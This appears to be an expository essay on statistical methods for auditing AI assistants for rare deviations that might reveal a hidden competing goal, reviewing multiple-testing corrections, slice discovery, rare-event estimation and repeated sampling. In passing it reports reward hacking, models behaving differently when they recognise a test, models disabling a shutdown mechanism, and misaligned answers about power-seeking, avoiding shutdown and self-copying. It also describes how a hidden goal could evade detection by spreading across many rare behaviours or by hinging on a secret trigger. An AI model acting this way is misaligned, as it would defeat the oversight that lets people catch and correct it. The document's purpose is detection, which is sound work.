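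In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient standard, which limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among everything a search reports. To keep it below 5%, the auditor ranks the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/N, and reports the first k features. With 1,000 features, twenty can qualify with p-values of 0.001, a threshold twenty times looser than Bonferroni's. If only one feature stands out, the two methods are equally strict. The lenient standard therefore helps detect a competing goal that leaves traces in many features, but not a single narrow trigger. The 5% limit applies to the whole list, so a developer can't assume that the most alarming item has only a 5% chance of being false.

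People are tempted to treat any result below a threshold as absent. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows a brain scan in which one region on the right side passed the corrected threshold, so the usual picture suggested a response on that side only. Drawing the weaker results faintly instead of deleting them revealed a similar response on the left. An auditor could likewise publish results that narrowly miss the threshold, with their uncorrected p-values, as candidates for the next round of tests.

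### When every trace is weak

A competing goal might affect dozens of features slightly and none of them strongly. *Higher criticism* is a test for this situation. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, introduce it with a story from the statistician John Tukey. A young scientist runs 250 tests and is delighted that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague explains that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's suggestion was to test whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Donoho and Jin do this at every significance level α up to some limit and take the largest score:

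HC = max over α of √N · (share of tests significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

In one simulation of higher criticism, 1,000 of a million tests had a real effect, each of only two standard deviations. The scores were clearly higher than in simulations without effects, while a Bonferroni correction would be expected to find fewer than one of the 1,000. But higher criticism only shows that some features matter, without identifying them. An auditor also has to be careful about features that overlap.

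There is also a limit that no test can overcome. Let the share of tests with a real effect be N^(−ϑ), and let each effect have a size of √(2r·ln N) standard deviations. When N is large, detection is possible only if r exceeds a boundary ρ:

- ρ = ϑ − 1/2, if ϑ is between 1/2 and 3/4
- ρ = (1 − √(1 − ϑ))², if ϑ is between 3/4 and 1

Above the boundary, the best test makes almost no errors, and higher criticism does as well without knowing ϑ or r. Below it, no test does much better than guessing. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, ϑ is 0.75 and ρ is 0.25, which puts the boundary at about 2.1 standard deviations. If only one matters, the boundary is at about 4.3. These figures are approximate because the theorem concerns the limit of very large N. Whether an effect reaches the boundary also depends on the amount of data. Collecting about twice as much data raises an effect of 1.5 standard deviations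 to 2.1.

### Confirmation on fresh data

Suppose that after reading three deviations, the auditor suspects they occurred because the requests mentioned a spouse. New data are easy to get from an AI system, so the auditor can write 100 new requests that mention a spouse and count the deviations. At the usual rate of 1%, only about 0.3% of such samples would contain five or more deviations, but if mentioning a spouse raises the rate to 20%, five or more are almost certain. The new sample tests only one feature, so the result needs no correction for the other features the auditor considered while reading, though testing ten suspected features would require a correction for ten tests.

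Fresh data also correct the estimated size of the effect. Bennett and colleagues warn of the *non-independence error*, in which researchers select the strongest results and then measure their strength on the same data. In World A, the class with the most deviations will usually have nine or ten, a rate of nearly 2%, but in a new sample its rate will be close to 1%, like the others.

### Searching for slices

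A *slice* is a group of inputs that share some attribute, and *slice discovery* is the search for slices on which a model performs badly. For example, some models trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment. They missed collapsed lungs in patients who had no drain yet and most needed a diagnosis. Most early methods searched tables and other data with listed attributes. Images are harder to search because they often lack labels for details such as a chest drain.

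In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) convert every image into a list of numbers, using a network that places images near text that describes them. Their method groups images that are close together and have similar errors, then looks for the phrase nearest to each group. To measure how often this works, they built 1,235 test cases with known bad slices, using photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino missed most of these slices, finding 36%, whereas earlier methods found at most 23%. It gave the exact name of the slice in 35% of cases.

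*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusions from such groups. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 images and described where they thought the model was failing. The researchers then found new images that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below normal. Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for groups from Domino, 49% for groups from a rival method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of errors.

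How well a description fitted the images didn't predict whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, the description was right 60% of the time, about the same as for the two methods' groups overall. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the methods select errors. A group may consist of misclassified photographs of broccoli on pizza even though the model recognises most other broccoli on pizza. Three students saw each group, and they disagreed about three quarters of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Similarly, an auditor who reads a hundred deviations and notices that most are about tax can't tell whether the model deviates more often on tax until someone counts the tax questions it handled without deviating.

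*BehaviorBox* (2025) applies slice discovery to language models by looking for groups of words in context to which two models assign different probabilities. But an auditor usually wants to know how the text the models generate differs, and other language models can help describe those differences.

### Language models that propose the patterns

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare a model before and after a modification. They group prompts by subject and collect replies from both versions. One language model reads about 20 pairs of replies from a group and writes a hypothesis about how the versions differ. A second language model uses the hypothesis to guess which version wrote each new reply. The researchers keep the hypotheses that lead to guesses significantly better than chance,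 using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate at 5%. An auditor could use the same method to compare requests that led to deviations with those that did not.

The researchers first instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, and ran the search four times for each. Every run recovered the persona from prompts about other subjects, and on average 65% of those subjects were enough to reveal it. They then tried three real modifications:

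- Training on another model's reasoning changed a great deal: on average, 108 of 135 hypotheses passed on prompts about personality and values.
- Editing ten facts in a model's memory gave 41 of 135. The edited model kept drifting towards the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and one of the edited facts concerned Albania's capital. A standard test with yes-or-no answers showed almost no change.
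- Making a model forget Harry Potter gave none of 135 in any of three runs, but 10 of 50 on prompts that asked it to complete factual statements.

The zero is encouraging, because a search that invents differences would have found some. But it is an imperfect test of false alarms, because the model had changed. A hypothesis can also pass if only part of it is true, because the second model can guess well from that part alone. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss rare failures, since it looks at typical replies. Rare failures are what concern an auditor with three deviations.

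The argument for letting the proposer read the replies is that it can find features nobody would have thought to list, such as Albania. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It studies decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. A language model reads 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and lists attributes that might matter. Because the list is complete before testing begins, the researchers know how many attributes to correct for, and they use a Bonferroni correction. For each attribute, they rewrite hundreds or thousands of applications in two versions, one with the attribute and one without, and count how often the decision flips in each direction. This shows that the attribute causes the difference, which finding a feature shared by several deviations cannot show by itself.

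They were looking for influences that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning, so they discarded attributes cited in more than 30% of the flipped decisions. Across seven models, they found unmentioned preferences for female and minority applicants, and some that earlier researchers had not tested for, such as for formal writing. In hiring, the effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points. To check the method, they told a model to secretly favour or disfavour certain attributes, and the search found 85% of these planted biases. It missed the others because it wrongly classified them as mentioned. When they repeated one search five times, it found the gender bias every time and the preference for proficient English four times, and no two runs contradicted each other.

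The evidence for individual attributes is weaker than this suggests. A third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. It is also difficult to rewrite an application so that only one thing changes, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes because the rewritten versions differed in other ways. The search also can't find attributes that the language model doesn't propose.

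### How often an unchecked search is wrong

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often language models report false patterns when they search without statistical tests. One model investigated another and reported patterns in its behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English, or drawing mostly right-handed people. The researchers tried five ways of searching, from asking the model about itself to letting an agent run experiments and keep a research log. They then tested each reported pattern with 100 new queries. On average, between 27% and 93% of the patterns reported in the text tasks were false.

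Their remedy uses *e-values*, which resemble the winnings from Brown's bets against Jones. A gambler stakes one dollar against the hypothesis that a pattern is absent, and the e-value is the money the gambler ends up with. The odds are set so that, if the pattern is absent, the gambler can't expect to end up with more than a dollar. A large sum is therefore evidence that the pattern exists. Researchers can multiply the winnings from successive bets on fresh data, so they can keep testing a promising pattern without invalidating the result. With 20 candidate patterns and a false discovery rate of at most 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 200, while ten findings need at least 20 each.

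Adding this test to the five searches brought the false discovery rate near or below the 10% limit in most cases, but the searches found 36% fewer true patterns on average with the same number of queries. Part of this loss arises because the auditor has to set the maximum number of candidates in advance. Madras and colleagues therefore developed DISCO, which bases the final threshold on the number actually tried. The tradeoff is that, in the basic version, the part of the program that chooses what to test next receives only a rough indication of how each candidate is doing, not the model's outputs.

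| Search | False share of reported patterns (text / images) | Confirmed patterns per run (text / images) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about itself | 93% / 67% | 1.0 / 3.6 |
| Agent that experiments | 27% / 53% | 4.0 / 3.5 |
| The same agent, with e-values | 2% / 10% | 3.0 / 2.4 |
| DISCO | 0% / 1% | 7.1 / 6.9 |

DISCO found more true patterns than the unchecked searches, so a search can be more reliable without finding less. But the researchers told each search what kind of behaviour to look for, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal couldn't do. They also caution that a pattern may hold only for the kind of prompts the search used.

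### Rewriting the theory automatically

A search can also look for a better theory instead of a shared feature. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) automates Agrawal and colleagues' method of comparing a simple theory with a powerful predictor. The predictor is Centaur, a language model trained on a large collection of psychology experiments. In the task studied, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts of known reliability approved of each. The program collects the choices that Centaur predicts noticeably better than the theory does, and gives them to another language model together with the theory, written as a few lines of code. That model rewrites the code, and the process repeats.

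The researchers ran the program ten times from each of three simple theories. After five rounds, the theories averaged 80.7 on a measure for which lower is better, and the best one scored 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. That theory gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, which makes psychological sense. But it was the best of 30 runs, and its score came from the same choices that had prompted the revisions. The measure also penalises a theory only for its number of parameters, and this kind of penalty did no better than chance in Cueva's simulations. The narrow advantage over Centaur could therefore be a product of the search.

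Binz and colleagues applied the method to people. To apply it to an assistant, the auditor would need a predictor trained on the assistant's record, and would then start from "helpful, with 1% noise".

### Patterns that need several features at once

A deviation may require a combination of features, such as a tax question from a married user who writes in French. *HiBug2* (2025), a method for finding slices in image data, identifies a weakness in searches that list every possible slice, which is that the number of combinations grows very quickly as attributes are added. 1,000 features form about 500,000 pairs, 166 million triples and 41 billion sets of four. Larger combinations also appear in fewer requests. If each feature is independently present in 5% of requests, a record of 10,000 requests contains about 25 with a given pair and about one with a given triple.

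The auditor can't tell from a single deviation which triple matters, because the request will have about 50 of the 1,000 features, and these form some 20,000 triples. Three deviations would be enough to identify it, because three random requests share only 0.0003 triples on average. But getting three deviations would take about 24,000 requests, even if the assistant deviated every time the features coincided.

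Given enough deviations, the auditor can find the three features one at a time instead of checking all 166 million triples. Every deviation has all three, so the auditor can find one, keep only the requests that have it, and look for the next. This shortcut fails if no single feature is more or less common among deviations than among other requests. Suppose each of two features is independently present in half of all requests, and an assistant deviates in 2% of requests that have exactly one of them and never otherwise. Half of the deviations will then have the first feature and half will have the second, just like the other requests. Finding this pattern requires searching through pairs, and similar patterns with more features soon become too numerous to check.

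If the deviation is repeatable, the auditor can avoid much of this search by rerunning the request with each of its 50 features removed in turn. If the assistant deviates only when all three features are present, the deviation will disappear in exactly three of the 50 versions.

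## Sampling studies: detecting rare deviations

An auditor can't search for what deviations have in common until there are some to compare, and an assistant that deviates once in 10,000 requests may produce none during testing. Suppose an auditor runs n independent requests and every answer fits the attributed goal. If the assistant deviates with probability p on each request, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 95% level, the auditor can rule out every rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate left satisfies

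(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean requests, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, so an assistant that handles a million requests a day could still deviate on 300 of them. The bound for any one class of request is weaker. If 500 of the clean requests were tax questions, the deviation rate for that class could still be 3/500, or 0.6%.

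The same equation gives the sample size needed to see a deviation. If deviations occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000 requests, an auditor needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But one deviation is too few for a feature search, which may need four or more that share a feature. When an auditor expects λ deviations, the chance of seeing three or fewer is approximately e^(−λ)·(1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6). This falls to 5% when λ is 7.75, so the auditor needs about 77,500 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least four. With 30,000 requests, that chance is 35%.

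### Test prompts and real use

These bounds apply only to requests like the ones tested. If a suite contains no tax questions, n is zero for tax questions, however many other prompts the assistant has passed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why ordinary test suites differ from real use: the suites may not cover everything users do, their designers choose difficult or adversarial prompts, and models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

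Williams and colleagues at OpenAI instead took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulated rates were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

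The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to the choice of conversations. At the simulated rate, a sample of 100,000 conversations would contain no cases 18% of the time. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3 per 100,000, less than a tenth of the real rate.

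### Rare on every prompt, or common on rare prompts

If the assistant's overall deviation rate is 1 in 10,000, it may deviate with that probability on every prompt, or it may always deviate on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one deviation in 30,000 runs.

| Sampling plan | 1 in 10,000 on every prompt | Always, on one prompt in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
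| 30,000 prompts, once each | 95% | 95% |
| 300 prompts, 100 times each | 95% | 3% |
| One prompt, 30,000 times | 95% | 0.01% |

If the behaviour is rare on every prompt, the auditor can repeat whatever prompts are at hand. If it is common but only on rare prompts, the auditor needs a wide range of prompts to find it. An auditor who doesn't know which is the case should use as many different prompts as possible, since this is never worse for finding a first deviation. The auditor can then rerun the prompt that produced it 100 times to tell the two cases apart. An assistant that always deviates on that prompt will do so every time, while one that deviates with probability 1 in 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of deviating again in those 100 runs.

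Real models can deviate on many prompts, but only rarely on each one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

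Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and with so many answers, even rare errors matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge wrongly flags far fewer than one answer in 10,000, at least for Olmo's answers.

The probabilities also depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst of the 25 rephrasings. Running the original wording 10,000 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

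### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

When a deployment will be much larger than any practical test, an auditor can try to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's output for that prompt shows the behaviour. The auditor can use these probabilities to see which prompts came closest to causing the behaviour, even if none did. If the behaviour is producing one particular sentence, finding the probability takes little computation and no sampling, because the auditor can multiply the model's probabilities for the successive tokens.

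Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it approximately follows

−ln Q(n) = C·n^(−k)

where C and k are constants to estimate from the test. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and under the formula it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in n. One prompt in 10,000 would then reach 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 would reach 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%. After a test of 1,000 prompts that probably produced no deviation, the auditor can expect a deployment of 100,000 to include a prompt on which the model deviates about once in 60 runs.

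Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which turns the formula into a straight line when plotted against ln n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores. The justification is extreme value theory, which shows that the maxima of large samples from many distributions follow one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with how language models' errors fall during training.

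Their first test set concerned misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for information about it. The behaviour tested was usually producing one fixed harmful sentence, or a keyword within it. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for much larger sets, and compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

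| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a given elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance that at least one output shows the behaviour | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been wrong by factors in the thousands. When the forecasts for 90,000 prompts were based on 900, 86% were within a factor of ten. The extreme-value method gave underestimates 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are a concern because they give false reassurance.

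A fixed sentence is a narrow definition of misuse, so Jones and colleagues also sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained the keyword. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when they assumed it would stay at the highest value seen in the test. The forecasts were correct in 75% of the cases where the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set.

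The second test set is closer to the question of competing goals. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives an assistant, for fields such as sales and medicine. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, each with one misaligned answer. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were wrong by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast for questions where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. For those questions, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. Forecasts of the share of system prompts that made a misaligned answer more likely than not were wrong by about one order of magnitude on average, compared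 with four for the bell curve.

Jones and colleagues studied only differences in the number of prompts between testing and deployment, not differences in the prompts themselves, and their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. They also acknowledge that a test set may be too small to show how the extremes behave. This is a serious limitation if deviations depend on a trigger. When no tested prompt contains the trigger, the ten highest scores do not reflect it, and the line fitted to them describes other weaknesses. The method suits behaviour that becomes gradually more likely from one prompt to the next.

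### Importance sampling

An auditor can also make a rare behaviour more common and then correct for the change. This is *importance sampling*. The auditor draws outputs from a modified distribution q instead of the original distribution p, and weights each output y by p(y)/q(y):

estimated rate = (1/N) Σ h(y)·p(y)/q(y)

Here N is the number of outputs, and h(y) is 1 if output y shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Suppose an assistant gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 runs, and a modified version gives it half the time. Each bad answer from the modified version then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The modified version will give about 50 bad answers in 100 runs, so the estimate will be close to 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need a million runs to be as precise.

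A behaviour can usually occur in many ways, and the modified version may favour different ones from the original assistant. Suppose 90% of the original assistant's bad answers use a wording that the modified version produces only once in 100,000 runs. In about 999 out of 1,000 tests of 100 runs each, that wording will not appear, and the estimate will be about ten times too low. In the remaining test, it will appear with a weight of 9, and the estimate will be about 900 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every auditor will get one that is too low and will see no sign of the error in the sample.

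*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applied importance sampling to prompts. It estimated how often a random prompt would lead to a particular token in three small language models, with one, two and four layers, that always chose the most likely next token. The prompts came from eight sources, such as random Spanish words or fragments of computer code. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running about 4.3 billion prompts per source. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000.

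One method changed the odds of the tokens at each position in the prompt separately. Another took a random walk through possible prompts, replacing one token at a time and favouring prompts that gave the target token a high score. Wu and Hilton graded an estimate e of a true probability p by p/e − ln(p/e) − 1, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. On the four-layer model, the random walk averaged 1.48, the simpler method 1.92 and the best constant guess 2.62. An estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high would score 1.48.

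Wu and Hilton reached even this modest accuracy only by first adjusting the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which an auditor wouldn't know. Estimates based on the models' internal activations did worse on average than both methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that these estimates can be biased because they treat uncorrelated parts of the activations as independent.

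Importance sampling over prompts also fails if nobody can find a prompt that causes the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. The probability of a particular output is easy to calculate, but finding an input that produces it is computationally infeasible. An assistant whose deviations depended on a secret key would present the same obstacle.

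Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often a rare output occurs by chance. Angell and colleagues made harmful answers more common by shifting a model's internal activations, and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, but they needed examples of harmful and harmless text to construct the shift.

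Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust the model's weights instead, without needing any examples of the behaviour. For most of their tests, they repeat these steps 300 times:

1. The modified model writes 128 outputs.
2. The algorithm adjusts the weights to increase a signal associated with the behaviour, such as the probability of a target word. A penalty discourages the modified model from moving too far from the original.
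3. If the ratios p(y)/q(y) have become too uneven, the algorithm strengthens the penalty. Otherwise it relaxes it.

It then draws fresh outputs from the modified model and calculates the estimate. Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. In most events, a particular word appeared in a continuation of 10 to 50 tokens. They chose such events because their true probability is easy to calculate, even when as low as one in a billion.

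For words with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million of appearing in a 50-token continuation by GPT-2, about 1,100 samples brought 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even including the training of the modified model, the method used about 950 times less compute than ordinary sampling.

The gains were smaller for more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in any order, the method needed up to 196 times fewer samples and up to 11 times less compute. For the more common of these events, it used more compute than ordinary sampling once training was included. Yang and colleagues warn that an observer can't tell from the ratios whether the modified model has missed some way for the event to occur. An auditor would also need a suitable signal, which is simple for a particular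 word but much harder for a behaviour such as "steers taxpayers towards a product".

### Sequential simulation

*Sequential simulation* reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a method called RareTrap, which requires no access to a model's weights or probabilities. RareTrap begins with 1,000 random prompts and scores how severe the behaviour is in each reply. The 100 prompts with the most severe replies set a threshold, and small random changes to them yield 900 more prompts that also reach it. The method repeats this with higher thresholds until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target severity. Each intermediate threshold contributes a factor of one tenth to the estimated probability of reaching the target.

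Eshra and colleagues studied two wasteful behaviours in 12 models: replies of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition. For repetition in Qwen3-14B, the thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1 were 0.38, 0.57 and 0.65, and 41% of the last 1,000 prompts reached the target of 0.99. Each threshold contributes a factor of 0.1, so the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.41, or about 4 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with the same number of prompts would have found only one or two cases.

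The abstract reports estimates from "as few as 200 evaluations", but that figure applies only to common behaviour. RareTrap first runs 200 random prompts and, if at least 20 show the behaviour, reports their share. This happened in 16 of the 40 combinations of behaviour, prompt source and openly available model. The other 24 took between 1,900 and 3,700 prompts. In many of these the estimated rate was above 1%, so ordinary sampling with the same number of prompts would have found dozens of cases and also given a reasonable estimate. RareTrap's advantage over ordinary sampling is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, which exceeded 20,000 tokens on an estimated 3 in 10,000 prompts. For GPT-5.4 the estimate was 1.3%.

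These figures don't predict how often users will see the behaviour. RareTrap builds each prompt from 40 tokens picked at random, based on how a small language model represents its vocabulary, and the tokens need not make sense together. Changing which model supplied the vocabulary reduced the estimated rate of very long replies from 55% to 0.9% for one Nvidia model. Eshra and colleagues describe the rates as controlled reference measures for comparing models on the same prompts. They checked four combinations against ordinary sampling and found good agreement, but did not validate estimates for much rarer behaviour.

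The method also depends on a graded measure of severity. If the target is a reply of 20,000 tokens, a reply of 5,000 is closer to it than a reply of 500, so the method can approach the target through intermediate thresholds. If replies are scored only as "deviated" or "did not deviate", there are no intermediate thresholds to use.

### What a rate leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of a deviation rate doesn't show whether the deviations share a cause. The rate is 1% in both World A and World B.

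Importance sampling and sequential simulation can help auditors look for the cause of a rare behaviour, because they produce many examples of it. But the auditor has to check whether a feature that these examples share comes from the model or from the sampling method. In nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that reached the token limit, hidden reasoning had used up the whole allowance, which is a useful clue to the cause. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial random prompts but only about 30% by the last stage. A feature that helped prompts pass the filter would therefore also have become more common, and could be mistaken for a cause of long replies.

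All these estimates also require someone to have already named the behaviour. Williams and colleagues therefore search the simulated replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour before deciding what to count. Applied retrospectively, this search would have found calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. They set the threshold for detecting a new behaviour at about 0.003% of conversations, which is the bound the rule of three gives when 100,000 conversations show no sign of the behaviour.

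A competing goal could stay below that threshold by producing many different behaviours. Suppose it leads to ten kinds of deviation, each occurring in 1 of every 100,000 requests. A test of 30,000 requests has a 95% chance of containing at least one deviation and will contain three on average, but there is a 69% chance that no kind will appear twice. An auditor who counts each kind separately will probably see what look like a few isolated accidents, and will connect them only by asking what they would all help to achieve.

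## Repeated-sampling experiments: chance or a consistent tendency

After finding a deviation, an auditor can run the same prompt again, a hundred times if necessary. A language model starts each run with no memory of the previous ones, unlike a person asked the same question twice, so repetition measures how much its response to that prompt varies by chance. *The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele and colleagues, goes further and uses the variation between runs as evidence about whether capable models fail by pursuing the wrong goals. Judging that inference requires knowing what makes runs differ.

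### Runs, wordings and questions

Whether an answer deviates can vary between runs of one prompt, between paraphrases of that prompt, and between prompts that ask for different things. To separate these sources of variation, the auditor needs to include all three in one experiment, for example 100 tax questions in 10 wordings each, with 20 runs of each wording. Each of the 20,000 answers scores 1 if it is a deviation and 0 otherwise. If a tenth of them are deviations, the scores have a total variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is the sum of the variance between questions, between wordings of the same question, and between runs of the same wording.

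| How the assistant deviates | Variance between runs | Between wordings | Between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time, on every wording of every question | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Always, on one wording in ten of each question | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Always, on one question in ten, however worded | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

These are the true values. With only 20 runs per wording and a true rate of 10%, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points by chance alone. The auditor has to allow for this before attributing a difference to the wording.

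In the first row, the deviation comes from randomness in the policy itself. In the other two, a feature of the prompt determines it, so the residual is structured even if the auditor can't yet identify the feature. Either a competing goal or a mistake could produce any of the three patterns.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, made a similar split for 20 short factual questions. They asked each question neutrally and with two irrelevant additions, such as the offer of a tip or a threat, and collected 20 answers to each version. Another language model sorted the 60 answers into groups that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. They measured the spread over these groups by its entropy, the average surprise at learning which group an answer belongs to:

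H(G) = I(G;V) + H(G|V)

Here G is the group and V the version of the question. The last term is the spread among answers to the same version, and I(G;V) is the extra spread that appears when the versions are pooled. Wherever a model's answers varied appreciably, the spread within versions was several times larger than I(G;V). Graham and colleagues call the spread within versions "undirected" and the extra spread "directed", but "directed" here means only that the version helps to predict the answer, not that the answers serve some purpose.

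Even a model with settled aims can give conflicting answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference between the options. Ambiguity affected the models that disabled a shutdown mechanism, which resolved unclear instructions differently from run to run. In their main test, Graham and colleagues therefore used 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic hardly contradicted themselves, with a spread over 20 answers equivalent to 1.06 equally common positions.

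Models trained on narrow, harmful data did much worse. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions, and when asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers. It is hard to say which goal an auditor should attribute to such a model. This version had also lost 16 percentage points on a mathematics test, so damage to its abilities may explain some of the contradictions. With only 20 answers per sample, a position that a model takes in 1% of runs would be missing from 82% of samples.

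### Variation from the hardware

Runs can differ even at temperature 0, when the software always picks the most likely token. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can slightly change the sum. That order depends on how many requests the hardware is processing together. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the same prompt can therefore produce different text when it is processed alone and when it is processed in a batch with others. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as a primary reason why most online models look random to their users, and that OpenAI warns developers that identical requests may get slightly different outputs.

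Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on four small open models by running the same tests on 12 set-ups that differed in graphics processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,200 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both figures were zero.

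In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one word differs, the rest of the reasoning can change too, which is why models that reason at length vary most.

Variance between runs mixes the randomness of the policy with rounding errors. An auditor who controls the hardware can repeat the runs with 32-bit arithmetic and see how much variation is left. Rounding can only change the choice between tokens with nearly equal probabilities, but even a harmless change of word may lead to a deviation several paragraphs later. Rounding errors can also vary with batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service. Deviations caused by rounding could therefore cluster at busy hours and produce a structured residual unrelated to any goal.

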